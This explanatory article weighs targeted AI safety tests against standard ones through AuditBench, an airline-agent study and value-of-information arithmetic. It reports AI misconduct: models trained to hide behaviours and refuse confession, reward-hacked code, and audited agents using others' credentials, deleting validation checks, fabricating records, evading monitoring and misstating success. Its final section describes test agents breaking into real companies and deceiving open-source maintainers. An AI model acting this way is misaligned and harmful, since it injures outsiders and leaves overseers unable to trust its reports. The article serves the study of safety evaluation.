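# Evaluating and accepting targeted AI safety tests that help on average but harm some cases

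## What targeted safety tests are and how their gains and losses are counted

A targeted safety test checks an AI system for one suspected fault, or spends most of its effort where the examiner suspects faults. Ordinary testing samples the system's behaviour roughly evenly. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors use both kinds on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents. The argument for targeting is that serious faults are often rare, so ordinary testing can run for a long time without finding one. But effort spent on one suspicion can't be spent on others, and on some systems a targeted test does worse than the ordinary testing it replaces. Anyone evaluating such a test has to weigh its gains in some cases against its losses in others.

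Both kinds of test are safety evaluations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a safety evaluation in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of what the model can do.

### Tests and interventions

A safety test may target a fault, a group of users or a situation. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose a situation when it tested three Anthropic models for signs of misbehaviour. In its simulated scenarios, the model works as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory.

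The standard test is the testing an auditor would do on the same budget without the targeted test. A targeted test's gains and losses are measured against that baseline. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared many auditing methods this way in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, and then trained them not to confess. The behaviours came from a list of 14 that includes constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right. By default the auditor can only chat with the target, so the default audit is a standard test.

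One of the targeted tests in the comparison adds the output of Petri, a program that expands short written scenarios into long conversations with the target model and scores how worrying the replies are. Petri's stock scenarios mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, so an auditor that relies on them looks for sabotage first. With Petri, the auditor identified the hidden behaviour in 30.9% of runs, against 35.5% by default. Detection rates for some behaviours changed much more, in both directions. Petri helped the auditor catch models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but made it worse at catching models that withhold information out of concern for animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

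The budget has to be equal because more testing generally finds more. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI evaluation in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved an agent's performance on simulated hacking exercises by up to 59%. OpenAI recommends that evaluators keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed in a controlled comparison of two AI systems, and a comparison of two tests needs the same controls. AuditBench only partly equalizes the budget. The auditor has the same limit on how much it can write with and without Petri, but Petri's own conversations, which start from 106 different scenarios for each model, use additional computing. That extra computing cannot explain why the auditor did worse overall with Petri, though it may make the gains look larger than they are.

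A test can also be targeted in how it distributes its effort. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) used 824 recorded trials of an airline customer-service agent, spread over 70 scenarios, to study which trials an evaluator should run when only a small number are possible. They gave each scenario an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action. Their standard test rotates evenly through the scenarios. Their targeted test starts from facts known in advance, such as whether a payment is involved, then shifts trials towards scenarios where failures are appearing and would have a high impact. With 50 trials, the targeted test found failures worth 215.4 impact points on average, compared with 62.2 for the standard test.

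Their procedure uses the impact score to choose scenarios and is also graded on it, which biases the comparison somewhat in its favor. But a simpler procedure that followed failure rates alone still reached 166.2, so most of the advantage comes from avoiding scenarios that never fail. Rotating evenly through the scenarios spent about a third of the trials on those. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows, and at 700 trials the totals were 1,053.6 for their procedure and 858.0 for even rotation. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a scenario that received few trials should be treated as unexamined, not as verified safe.

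An intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI system for safety, such as new training, a filter or an edited instruction. Anthropic describes one in its 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models being tested broke into real computer systems. The company had built training exercises by adding legitimate obstacles that made ordinary tasks impossible. The model is rewarded only if it accepts failure and does not try to get around the obstacle.

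### Two decisions

Adopting a test and adopting the change it prompts are separate decisions, though in practice they tend to merge. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on release. Someone who sees that the model ended this cycle safer or less safe can easily credit or blame the test for what the fix did.

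The decision about the test depends on whether auditors would find more of the faults that matter with it than with the standard test. The decision about the intervention depends on whether the people who use the system or are affected by it would be better off after the change. Both decisions arose with Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious of the four incidents.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with the impossible-task exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. That version also carried a new penalty for needless clarifying questions, so the comparison did not isolate the exercises. Anthropic chose the version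 without the exercises and now regards removing them as a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a mid-training copy of Mythos 5 on a wider set of such exercises and measured its biased reasoning, the habit of explaining away evidence that stands in the way of a task. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

That decision concerned an intervention. After the incidents, Anthropic made one about a test, adding to its pre-release testing a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lies outside the systems the model has permission to attack. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These results are a reason to keep the exercise, at least if it resembles real conditions closely enough, which Anthropic doubts. They do not determine what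 the company should change in its training or how much loss of usability it should accept in return.

A good test can lead to a poor change. In a post on its safety training, Anthropic reports that developers can suppress bad behaviour by training a model directly on situations like those in a test, but that the improvement may not carry over to other situations. The change can also cause harm. A model that declines every question about suicide would score well on a count of refusals but would give no help to a person in crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* relays the company's advice to measure refusals of harmless requests alongside compliance with harmful ones. Conversely, a single expensive investigation may expose a flaw that is cheap to repair, and the repair is then worth making even though the investigation is not worth repeating on every model.

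### Cases, effects and losses

A case is the unit in which one counts effects. In AuditBench it is one audited model, and in the airline study one scenario. For an intervention it is usually one prompt or one user. The effect on a case is the result with the targeted test minus the result without it, for the same case:

effect = result with the targeted test − result with the standard test

An intervention's effect is the changed system's result minus the unchanged system's result. Results need a scale on which higher is better, so that a negative effect always means a loss.

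One of the AuditBench models has a hidden hostility to AI regulation. The default auditor identified it in 1 of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then gave the auditor a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features a person can label. Some of the features concerned AI governance, and the auditor followed them up with questions about policy. It identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs. The detection rate rose from about 6% to 50%, a gain of about 44 percentage points on that case.

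Each set of 64 Petri runs pools four models trained in different ways to have the same behaviour, so the drop from 60 detections to 37 is a total over four cases and does not by itself rule out a gain in one of them. Small effects are also hard to see in so few runs. If a test truly lowers the chance of detection in one model from 60% to 50%, an estimate based on sixteen runs under each condition has a standard error of about 17 points, which is larger than the 10-point fall itself.

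Losses come in four kinds:

- The targeted test can miss faults that the standard test would have found, as Petri's users did with the animal-welfare models.
- It can raise false alarms, which send auditors after faults the system does not have and may lead a developer to make a needless or harmful change.
- It can harm people outside the test, as in the break-ins at three organisations that Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed in July 2026.
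- It can take money, computing or staff time from other tests, which then run on a smaller scale or not at all.

A comparison of detection rates directly shows only missed faults. It also reflects lost budget if it covers the whole audit, because the displaced tests would have found something, but not if it covers only the two tests being compared. False alarms need a separate count of wrong accusations and their consequences. Detection rates also don't measure the damage a test does to an outside company's records.

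### A running example

The following example is invented. It includes missed faults and leaves out the other three kinds of loss, so that the arithmetic stays simple.

An auditor has 100 models, each with one hidden fault, and can run only one test on each. Each model is a case, and its result is the chance that the test detects the fault. On 5 models, the standard test almost always misses the fault and the targeted test almost always detects it. On 25 models, the targeted test is somewhat less likely than the standard test to detect the fault. On the remaining 70, the two tests are equally likely to detect it.

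| Number of models | Chance of detection, standard test | Chance of detection, targeted test | Effect on each model | Change in expected number of faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 90% | +80 points | +4.0 |
| 25 | 60% | 50% | −10 points | −2.5 |
| 70 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 43.5% (average) | 45.0% (average) | +1.5 points (average) | +1.5 |

The auditor can expect to find 43.5 of the 100 faults with the standard test and 45 with the targeted test. The average effect is a gain of 1.5 points, although no single model has an effect of that size, and the median effect is zero. Five times as many models lose as gain, but the total effect is positive because each gain is eight times as large as each loss.

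These are true chances of detection, which a real auditor would have to estimate from a limited number of runs. The example does not specify how serious each fault is. The five faults that the standard test nearly always misses could be the most dangerous in the collection or the most trivial, and so could the faults in the 25 models where detection becomes less likely. The example also does not specify whether anyone could identify the five models beforehand and keep the standard test for the rest.

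From the same table, one auditor could truthfully report that the targeted test finds more faults on average, and another that it makes detection less likely in a quarter of the models and more likely in a twentieth. Should an auditor adopt the test, and what would a report need to include for readers to judge that decision?

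## Why most targeted tests change nothing and a few change a great deal

Finding an additional fault helps only if somebody then acts differently. If the developer would have released or delayed the model anyway, the finding makes no difference to the people the model affects. Decision theorists use this principle to put a value on a test before anyone runs it.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard of Stanford University set out the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966). A person has to choose under uncertainty and can first obtain some information. Its value is the expected utility of choosing after seeing it, minus the expected utility of the best choice without it:

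V = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ E[U(a) | r] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here r is a possible test result, P(r) is its probability, a is an action such as releasing or delaying a model, and U(a) is the utility of that action. The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best action for each result, averaged over the results. The second is the expected utility of the one action that looks best on present knowledge. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test is worth nothing.

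Suppose a model has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. Releasing it with the fault causes a loss of 1,000 units. Delaying the release causes a loss of 30 units whether or not the fault exists, and the developer repairs any fault during the delay. Without a test, releasing causes an average loss of 20 units (2% of 1,000), which is less than 30, so the developer releases the model. Now suppose a targeted test catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound models. The developer delays the release after any alarm.

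| Model and test result | Probability | Effect of having the test | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, alarm | 1.60% | +970 | +15.52 |
| Faulty, no alarm | 0.40% | 0 | 0 |
| Sound, alarm | 0.98% | −30 | −0.29 |
| Sound, no alarm | 97.02% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | | +15.23 |

In 97.4% of cases, the test doesn't change what the developer does. In 1.6% it saves 970 units, the cost of a faulty release minus the cost of the delay, and in 0.98% it wastes 30 units. The average gain is 15.2 units, so the test is worth running if it costs less than that. A developer that used it on 50 models would have a 45% chance of never seeing it save anything, so judging such a test by its track record takes a large sample.

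A perfect test, with no misses and no false alarms, would be worth 19.4 units (2% of 970). An auditor can calculate this maximum before designing a test, and a test that costs more isn't worth running, however accurate it is.

The targeted test is worth 15.2 units more than no test. An auditor choosing between two tests needs the difference between their values. If the standard test on the same budget would catch 30% of these faults, with the same rate of false alarms, it is worth 5.5 units, and the targeted test is worth 9.7 more.

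### How the value changes with the odds

Delaying is the better choice whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 3%, because 3% of 1,000 is 30. The chance is 2% before the test, 62% after an alarm, and about 0.4% after a clean result. The test is valuable because an alarm raises the chance above 3%, which changes the developer's decision. When the initial chance is very low or fairly high, the same test may not change the decision.

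| Chance of a fault | Best choice without a test | Value with 1% false alarms | Value with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Release | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2% | Release | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| 3% | Either | 23.0 | 20.4 |
| 10% | Delay | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 20% | Delay | 0 | 0 |

The test is most useful when the developer is undecided about releasing the model. If the chance of a fault is 20%, the developer should delay whatever the result, because the test misses a fifth of faults and even a clean result leaves too much risk. If the chance is 0.2%, the developer should release whatever the result, because the test also flags 10% of sound models, so fewer than 2% of alarms are genuine.

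A free test can't have a negative value if people respond to it sensibly, because they can ignore it. Developers can't always do so. If company policy requires a delay after every alarm, the test in the 0.2% case with 10% false alarms loses about 1.4 units per model. The policy causes this loss, but comparing outcomes with and without the test would make the test appear responsible.

False alarms matter less when the initial chance is 2%. Raising their rate from 1% to 10% lowers the test's value only from 15.2 to 12.6, because a needless delay does much less harm than a faulty release. The developer should act on alarms unless the test wrongly flags more than half of sound models. If delays did more harm, the tolerable rate of false alarms would be lower.

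The pattern of rare large gains also depends on what the developer would do without the test. If each model had a 10% chance of a fault, the developer would delay them all. A test with 1% false alarms then avoids the 30-unit loss from delay on the 89% of models that are sound and pass, but leaves the developer 970 units worse off than delay would on the 2% that are faulty and pass. The test now usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss, so someone who watched a short run of cases would probably see only gains.

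All of this assumes that the developer can act on the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) includes a formal proposition that evaluation has value only through repairs that depend on its results, and compares it with one firm's record over five months. Evaluators delivered findings every fortnight, but the firm changed its production system only three times. That suggests repairs were scarcer than information, though bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same record. The study could not estimate what the evaluations were worth because the firm had evaluated every part of the deployment, leaving no unevaluated part for comparison.

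A test can affect decisions other than release. *From More to Better* (2026) gives the example of an evaluation that reveals a coding agent's weakness at a particular debugging task. Developers can use the result to find and fix the weakness, but whether it should block release depends on how often users run into it and how serious the consequences are. In other evaluations, a rare but damaging failure can justify stopping a launch even when average quality has improved. Each added evaluation also makes the whole set harder to interpret. The formula covers all these uses as long as the auditor counts every decision the result could change.

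### Deciding where to spend a small budget

The airline study by Maji and Ghose Chowdhury counts the failures an evaluator finds, weighted by impact, rather than measuring the value of information, which is harder. Their fixed rule scores impact from 1 for a lookup to 5 for an irreversible action. A change of record scores 4 if it involves a payment or a confirmation, and 3 otherwise.

The procedure keeps a running estimate of each scenario's failure rate and its uncertainty. Before each trial, it draws a plausible failure rate at random for every scenario, multiplies it by that scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. When a scenario has had few trials, its rate is uncertain, so the procedure sometimes draws a high value for it and may run it again. For scenarios that nobody has run, the procedure predicts a failure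 rate from 17 features of the task and gives that prediction the weight of two trials.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compared the procedure with an oracle, an imaginary evaluator that knows every recorded outcome in advance and picks the worst failures first. The table gives the share of the oracle's impact-weighted total that three procedures recovered. The simple rule ranks scenarios by impact score times observed failure rate, but picks a scenario at random in a tenth of its trials.

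| Trials | Even rotation | Simple rule | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.9% | 82.1% | 86.1% |
| 100 | 26.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| 300 | 37.0% | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| 700 | 81.2% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, the simple rule already provides most of the advantage over even rotation. The task features help a little at 50 and 100 trials, where the full procedure beats a version without them, but make no detectable difference after that. At 300 trials, the full procedure clearly beats the simple rule because it handles uncertainty more carefully. By 700 trials, the evaluator has used 85% of the records and every failure-seeking procedure has found nearly all the failures, so a small airline with that budget could safely choose the simplest one.

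The procedure also found more impact-weighted failures per dollar than even rotation did, with five times as many at 50 trials and 1.16 times as many at 700. The cost includes only the language model that played the customer, because the logs did not consistently record the agent's cost.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to other systems. The agent was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, working in a single airline simulation. It also failed often. The published cost figures imply about 22 failures in 50 trials under even rotation, so a failure-seeking procedure had failures to guide it almost at once. If a fault appeared only once in a thousand trials, the procedure would have to rely on the impact scores and task features alone. Serious faults in newer models may well be closer to that rate.

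The comparison also uses replayed data. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury collected the 824 trials once, then ran each procedure on them 30 times, shuffling the order of each scenario's trials every time. They used the same 30 shuffles for every procedure, which makes the comparison precise. But the replays change only the order of one agent's fixed outcomes, so they do not show how much the results would vary with another agent or another set of scenarios.

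The rule-based impact scores don't account for failures that turn out to be worse than their category suggests. A lookup scenario scores 1 even if the agent reveals another passenger's details while answering. Because the procedure gives more trials to scenarios with high scores, a scenario scored too low would get fewer trials, which would make the error harder to discover. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a poor score could leave consequential scenarios systematically undertested.

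The more serious limitation is that the objective counts the tenth failure of a scenario as much as the first. The cost figures imply that the procedure found about 44 failures in its 50 trials, with an average impact of 4.9 out of 5, so it was running irreversible-action scenarios almost exclusively. The records hold between 6 and 17 trials of each scenario, so the 50 trials could have covered as few as three scenarios.

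Some repetition is useful because a single failure may be a fluke. After several failures, though, the developer has decided to fix the scenario, so another failure has no value by Howard's formula. A better objective would credit the first convincing evidence of each distinct fault. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more varied or informative ones. The study is good evidence that rotating evenly through scenarios wastes a small testing budget, but weaker evidence that the evaluator learns 3.5 times as much.

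### A sixfold advantage that mostly disappeared

Faults in the testing equipment can also make a count of findings misleading. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) compared ways of scheduling an automated penetration tester, a program that looks for security holes by attacking a system with its owner's permission. Some schedulers adapted to earlier results, while others followed fixed priorities. In an exploratory first run, the adaptive schedulers collected six times as much graded evidence as the fixed ones on one of two practice targets.

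The evidence concerned generic security hygiene, and no scheduler reached the kind of vulnerability that the target was built to contain. One of the tools failed every time a scheduler used it, and the adaptive schedulers spent between 40% and somewhat over half of their budgets on it. The sixfold difference resulted from how the schedulers divided their steps around this broken tool, so it is not evidence of better investigation.

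Moutesidis repeated the comparison on five targets, three times each. The gap between the fixed and adaptive schedulers reappeared in nearly all the pairs where tool errors were common. He then removed the two known sources of tool failure and ran the comparison again with no errors. The fixed schedulers closed much of the gap and tied with the adaptive ones on two of the five targets. In the 225 runs across the three larger rounds, no scheduler captured a flag, the planted token that proves a successful break-in.

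This is one researcher's laboratory work on his own scanner, and a smaller adaptive advantage did remain on some targets. Still, the comparison suggests a way to check any study that reports a large gain from targeting, which is to repair or remove whatever is broken in the test and see how much of the gain remains. The check also applies to the airline study, because a scenario with a wrong reference answer would fail every time, and a procedure that follows failures would keep returning to it.

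### Finding faults and estimating how often they occur

The airline agent failed in about 44 of 50 trials under the targeted procedure and about 22 of 50 under even rotation. The agent and scenarios were the same, so the doubling came entirely from the choice of trials. Neither figure is the failure rate customers would experience, because customers don't bring the 70 scenarios in equal numbers.

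In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a Microsoft system for red teaming, which means attacking a model to expose its weaknesses. The system uses each result to choose the next attack, and it found more failures than a fixed list of prompts on every model where the two were compared. They caution that the results don't estimate how common failures are in deployment, because the system deliberately focuses on weaknesses that have already produced failures.

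An evaluator who wants to find failures concentrates trials where failures are likely. The most precise way to estimate average accuracy, however, can be to cover more scenarios with fewer trials of each, as Maji and Ghose Chowdhury note from earlier work.

An auditor can sometimes estimate how often failures occur from a targeted sample by recording each case's probability of being selected and weighting each failure by one divided by that probability. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 sessions, of which 500 look suspicious. An auditor picks 200 of the suspicious sessions at random and finds 40 failures, then picks 100 of the other 9,500 and finds one.

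- The raw failure rate in the sample is 41 out of 300, or 13.7%.
- Each suspicious session had a 40% chance of selection, so each failure among them stands for 2.5 failures, or 100 in total.
- Each ordinary session had a chance of about 1 in 95, so the single failure among them stands for 95.
- The estimate for all 10,000 sessions is 195 failures, or about 2%.

If the estimate is right, the raw rate overstates the true frequency about sevenfold. But nearly half of the estimate comes from one session, the only failure among the 100 ordinary sessions. With no failures in that group, the estimate would have been 1%, and with two it would have been 2.9%. Reweighting removes the bias of a targeted sample but leaves a lot of uncertainty about the cases the auditor rarely examined.

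It also requires every case to have had some chance of selection. If the auditor had read only suspicious sessions, weighting could not account for failures in the others. Adaptive procedures change the probabilities after every trial, so the evaluator has to record them at each draw. The simple rule in the airline study picks at random in a tenth of its trials, so every scenario still available has at least a 1 in 700 chance on each draw. That is enough for an unbiased estimate, but a failure with a weight of 700 would dominate it.

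The correction assumes that the system behaves the same way in the test as in use, which recent evidence from OpenAI gives reason to doubt. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three sources of evidence about whether OpenAI's models behave as intended. Static evaluations use fixed sets of tasks to test for known risks. Monitoring covers behaviour during training and deployment. In adversarial auditing, the most targeted of the three, AI agents with large computing budgets search for failures.

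Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the auditing agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that stood in their way and fabricating records without telling the user. A developer would want to know of such behaviour however rare it is. But the news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing the same publication, reports that the audits' findings depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real work.

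Static evaluations can overstate how often models fail in real use, even though they don't search for failures. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared a test of whether a coding agent heeds warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real use. All six OpenAI models they checked did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, as Infobae reports. The usual worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they detect a test.

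In 57% to 84% of test runs, the models remarked in their written reasoning that they were being tested, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases. That recognition alone doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Hsu and Arnesen told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its success rate did not change significantly. When they also told it what the evaluation measured, success shifted substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they worked out for themselves that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, an aim that would lead them to disregard the warnings.

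The test situations only approximately matched real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample. Even so, a developer who assumed that the models fail as often in use as on the test would have overestimated the danger for all six, and no reweighting of the test cases would have corrected the error. On another test, the same assumption could lead a developer to underestimate the danger.

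Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial conditions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, so the rates may not hold for other users. A sample of 8,600 sessions would most likely contain no example of a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions, and a targeted search would be a more practical way to find one.

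## What is lost when a targeted test is used

In the AuditBench experiments, the same auditor worked with different tools, so readers can compare the faults it missed with each one. Those audits involved nobody outside the laboratory, but several other safety tests in 2026 did reach outsiders, and some caused losses that a detection rate would not measure.

### How AuditBench compares tools

Sheshadri and colleagues made all 56 AuditBench models from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They trained four models to have each of the 14 hidden behaviours, each in a different way. Two learned the behaviour from 3,000 sample conversations that display it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictional model showed the behaviour.

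The researchers also varied how they trained the models not to confess. They trained one model in each pair on conversations with the confessions removed. They trained the other with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a stronger method that also shows the model the original confessions as examples of what not to write.

Claude Haiku 4.5 audited every model 16 times in each of 13 setups, for 896 audits per setup and 11,648 in total. One setup was the standard audit, which uses chat alone, and the other twelve each added a different tool to chat. Text that a tool returns doesn't count towards the auditor's limit of 25,000 tokens.

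Another language model judges the auditor's ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. A developer who received such a list about a real model might therefore have to investigate nine faults that the model doesn't have, even after a successful audit.

### Which audits improved and which got worse

Three of the tools give the auditor new ways to get text from the model. With text completion, the model continues a fragment of plain text outside the chat format. With user sampling, it writes what a user might say next. With prefilling, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply. Each tool also has a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the auditor receives all the results.

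Honesty steering shifts the model's internal activity as it writes, in a direction that the researchers calculated by comparing an honest reply with a deceptive one.

| Auditor's equipment | Successful audits | Difference from standard audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chat alone (standard audit) | 35.5% | |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 points |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 points |
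| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 points |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 points |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% | −4.6 points |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 points |

The three best tools all widen the auditor's search. Without scaffolding they made almost no difference, partly because the auditor rarely used them or used them badly. In two-thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the auditor never tried it. When it could prefill a reply, it often chose words that the audited model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded prompts also use compute that the token limit doesn't count, so some of their advantage may come from the extra compute.

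Most of the gain from the best tool, scaffolded text completion, came from the half of the models that were trained on documents. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% of those with KTO. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that learned from conversations. The document-trained models had learned their behaviour from plain text, which probably explains why asking them to continue plain text works so well. A developer whose model acquired a fault in some other way shouldn't expect the same gain.

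The 14 models trained on conversations and then with KTO were the hardest to audit. On these, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than the standard audit, and no tool beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity also helped on easy models and hurt on harder ones. Across five such tools, average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models that had the weaker training against confession. After the stronger KTO training, the average was below the standard audit by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with a real hidden fault, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying each tool on many kinds of model.

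Reporting only the most striking results for individual behaviours can also hide a net loss. Petri's best-known gain, 24 more detections among models that defer to mistaken users, nearly cancels its loss of 23 among the animal-welfare models. But based on the overall rates, there were about 41 fewer detections with Petri across the 896 audits. The net loss must therefore come from the other twelve behaviours, where Petri lowered detection by about 5.5 percentage points on average.

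The sparse autoencoder raised detection of one model's hostility to AI regulation from 1 to 8 of 16 runs, but it gave little benefit on any of the four groups as a whole. That 44-point gain adds only about 3 points to the average of a group of 14 models. On the same model, scaffolded text completion and scaffolded prefilling each identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, and a tool that describes internal activity in ordinary language identified it in 14.

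For some faults, though, one tool accounted for nearly all of the auditor's success. Some of the models give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treat everyone else normally. The standard audit rarely identified this behaviour, and none of the tools that examine internal activity helped. Scaffolded user sampling prompted the models to write messages from imaginary users, some of whom said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A policy of rejecting every tool that does worse on some other faults would have excluded this one.

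### How a tool can make an audit worse

Petri can draw the auditor away from questions that would have worked. It runs 106 scenarios three times each on the target model, producing about 318 conversations. A judge model scores them, and the auditor can read summaries of the 50 with the most concerning or bizarre behaviour. The summaries suggest hypotheses that the auditor almost never raises in standard audits, such as that the model is trying to preserve itself. In half of the audits where the auditor read the summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri.

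Auditors that read the summaries also questioned the model only about a third as often as standard auditors did. Reading doesn't count toward the token limit, so they must have used their tokens on longer questions or on something other than questions. Asking less makes the audit worse when ordinary questions work well. Standard auditors nearly always catch the animal-welfare models by talking to them, while auditors that read the summaries ask fewer and narrower questions and often miss them.

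Honesty steering can make an audit worse by giving the auditor false leads. The auditor gets two replies to every question, one steered and one unsteered, and steered models often admit to faults they don't have. The auditor treats the difference between the replies as a clue and uses part of its budget to investigate it. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, where many other tools helped, honesty steering lowered success by 11 points.

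Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the steering on 12 of the models, choosing a strength that produced plenty of evidence of the real fault while keeping the replies coherent. The tool still made audits worse, because the auditor had trouble separating true admissions from false ones. Checking whether a tool's output contains the right evidence would miss this problem. The researchers use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between how well a tool performs on such checks and how useful it is in an audit.

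An auditor can also misread correct evidence. Some AuditBench models respond to impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder highlighted directly relevant features, about input and output formats in competitive programming. But the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check whether the model wrote such code. Other models become much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the auditor mistook it for flattery.

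An auditor that misreads the tool's output ends up worse off than it would have been without the tool if it then uses its remaining questions to pursue the wrong interpretation, but the misreading alone doesn't cause this loss.

These problems call for different remedies. An auditor could limit displacement by asking its own questions before reading a tool's output, though none of the 13 configurations enforces that order. Knowing how often a tool produces admissions from models without a fault would help limit false leads, but AuditBench can't measure this because all 56 of its models have an implanted fault. Misreading depends more on the auditor, and a more capable one might draw the right conclusion from the same evidence.

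These losses may not generalise to other auditors or scenarios. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as auditors become more capable. A better auditor might also recognise false admissions and ignore irrelevant summaries. The Petri result depends on version 1 of Petri and its stock scenarios, which its developers didn't design to cover every behaviour in the collection. Scenarios closer to the implanted faults would probably help.

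The implanted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. The base model also has oddities, and an auditor that correctly reports one gets no credit. The main results all come from Llama, although the researchers also released versions built on Qwen 3 14B. The rate for any single model is uncertain because it comes from 16 runs. The evidence that tools can do harm is still strong, because the harm appears across many models and the audit records show how it happens. The size of the harm for another auditor or another kind of fault is much less certain.

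### Losses to people outside the test

A hacking evaluation can harm outsiders because it instructs an agent to break into something. To measure what the model can do, evaluators often turn off the filters that would block this behaviour in a released product. In 2026, several models in these evaluations acted against real people and organisations.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. The models had to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In a later assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

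Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation of seven models over 122 runs, in which testers deliberately gave the models internet access. In 10 runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

| Tester and model | Who bore the loss or risk | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
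| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company that shared its name with the fictional target | The model took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems, including a security company | The systems ran the model's malicious software, and the model used the security company's credentials to enter its database |
| Anthropic, internal research model | A company unconnected with the exercise | The model gained access to the company's application |
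| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties that Anthropic has not named | The model gained access to their systems |
| AISI, mostly Claude Mythos 5 | Open-source maintainers and other GitHub users | Agents tried to deceive them and get them to accept or run harmful code |

None of these people or companies had agreed to take part, and some did not know anything had happened. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity themselves. Anthropic did not identify the January incident until August, so those affected went about seven months without a warning from the company.

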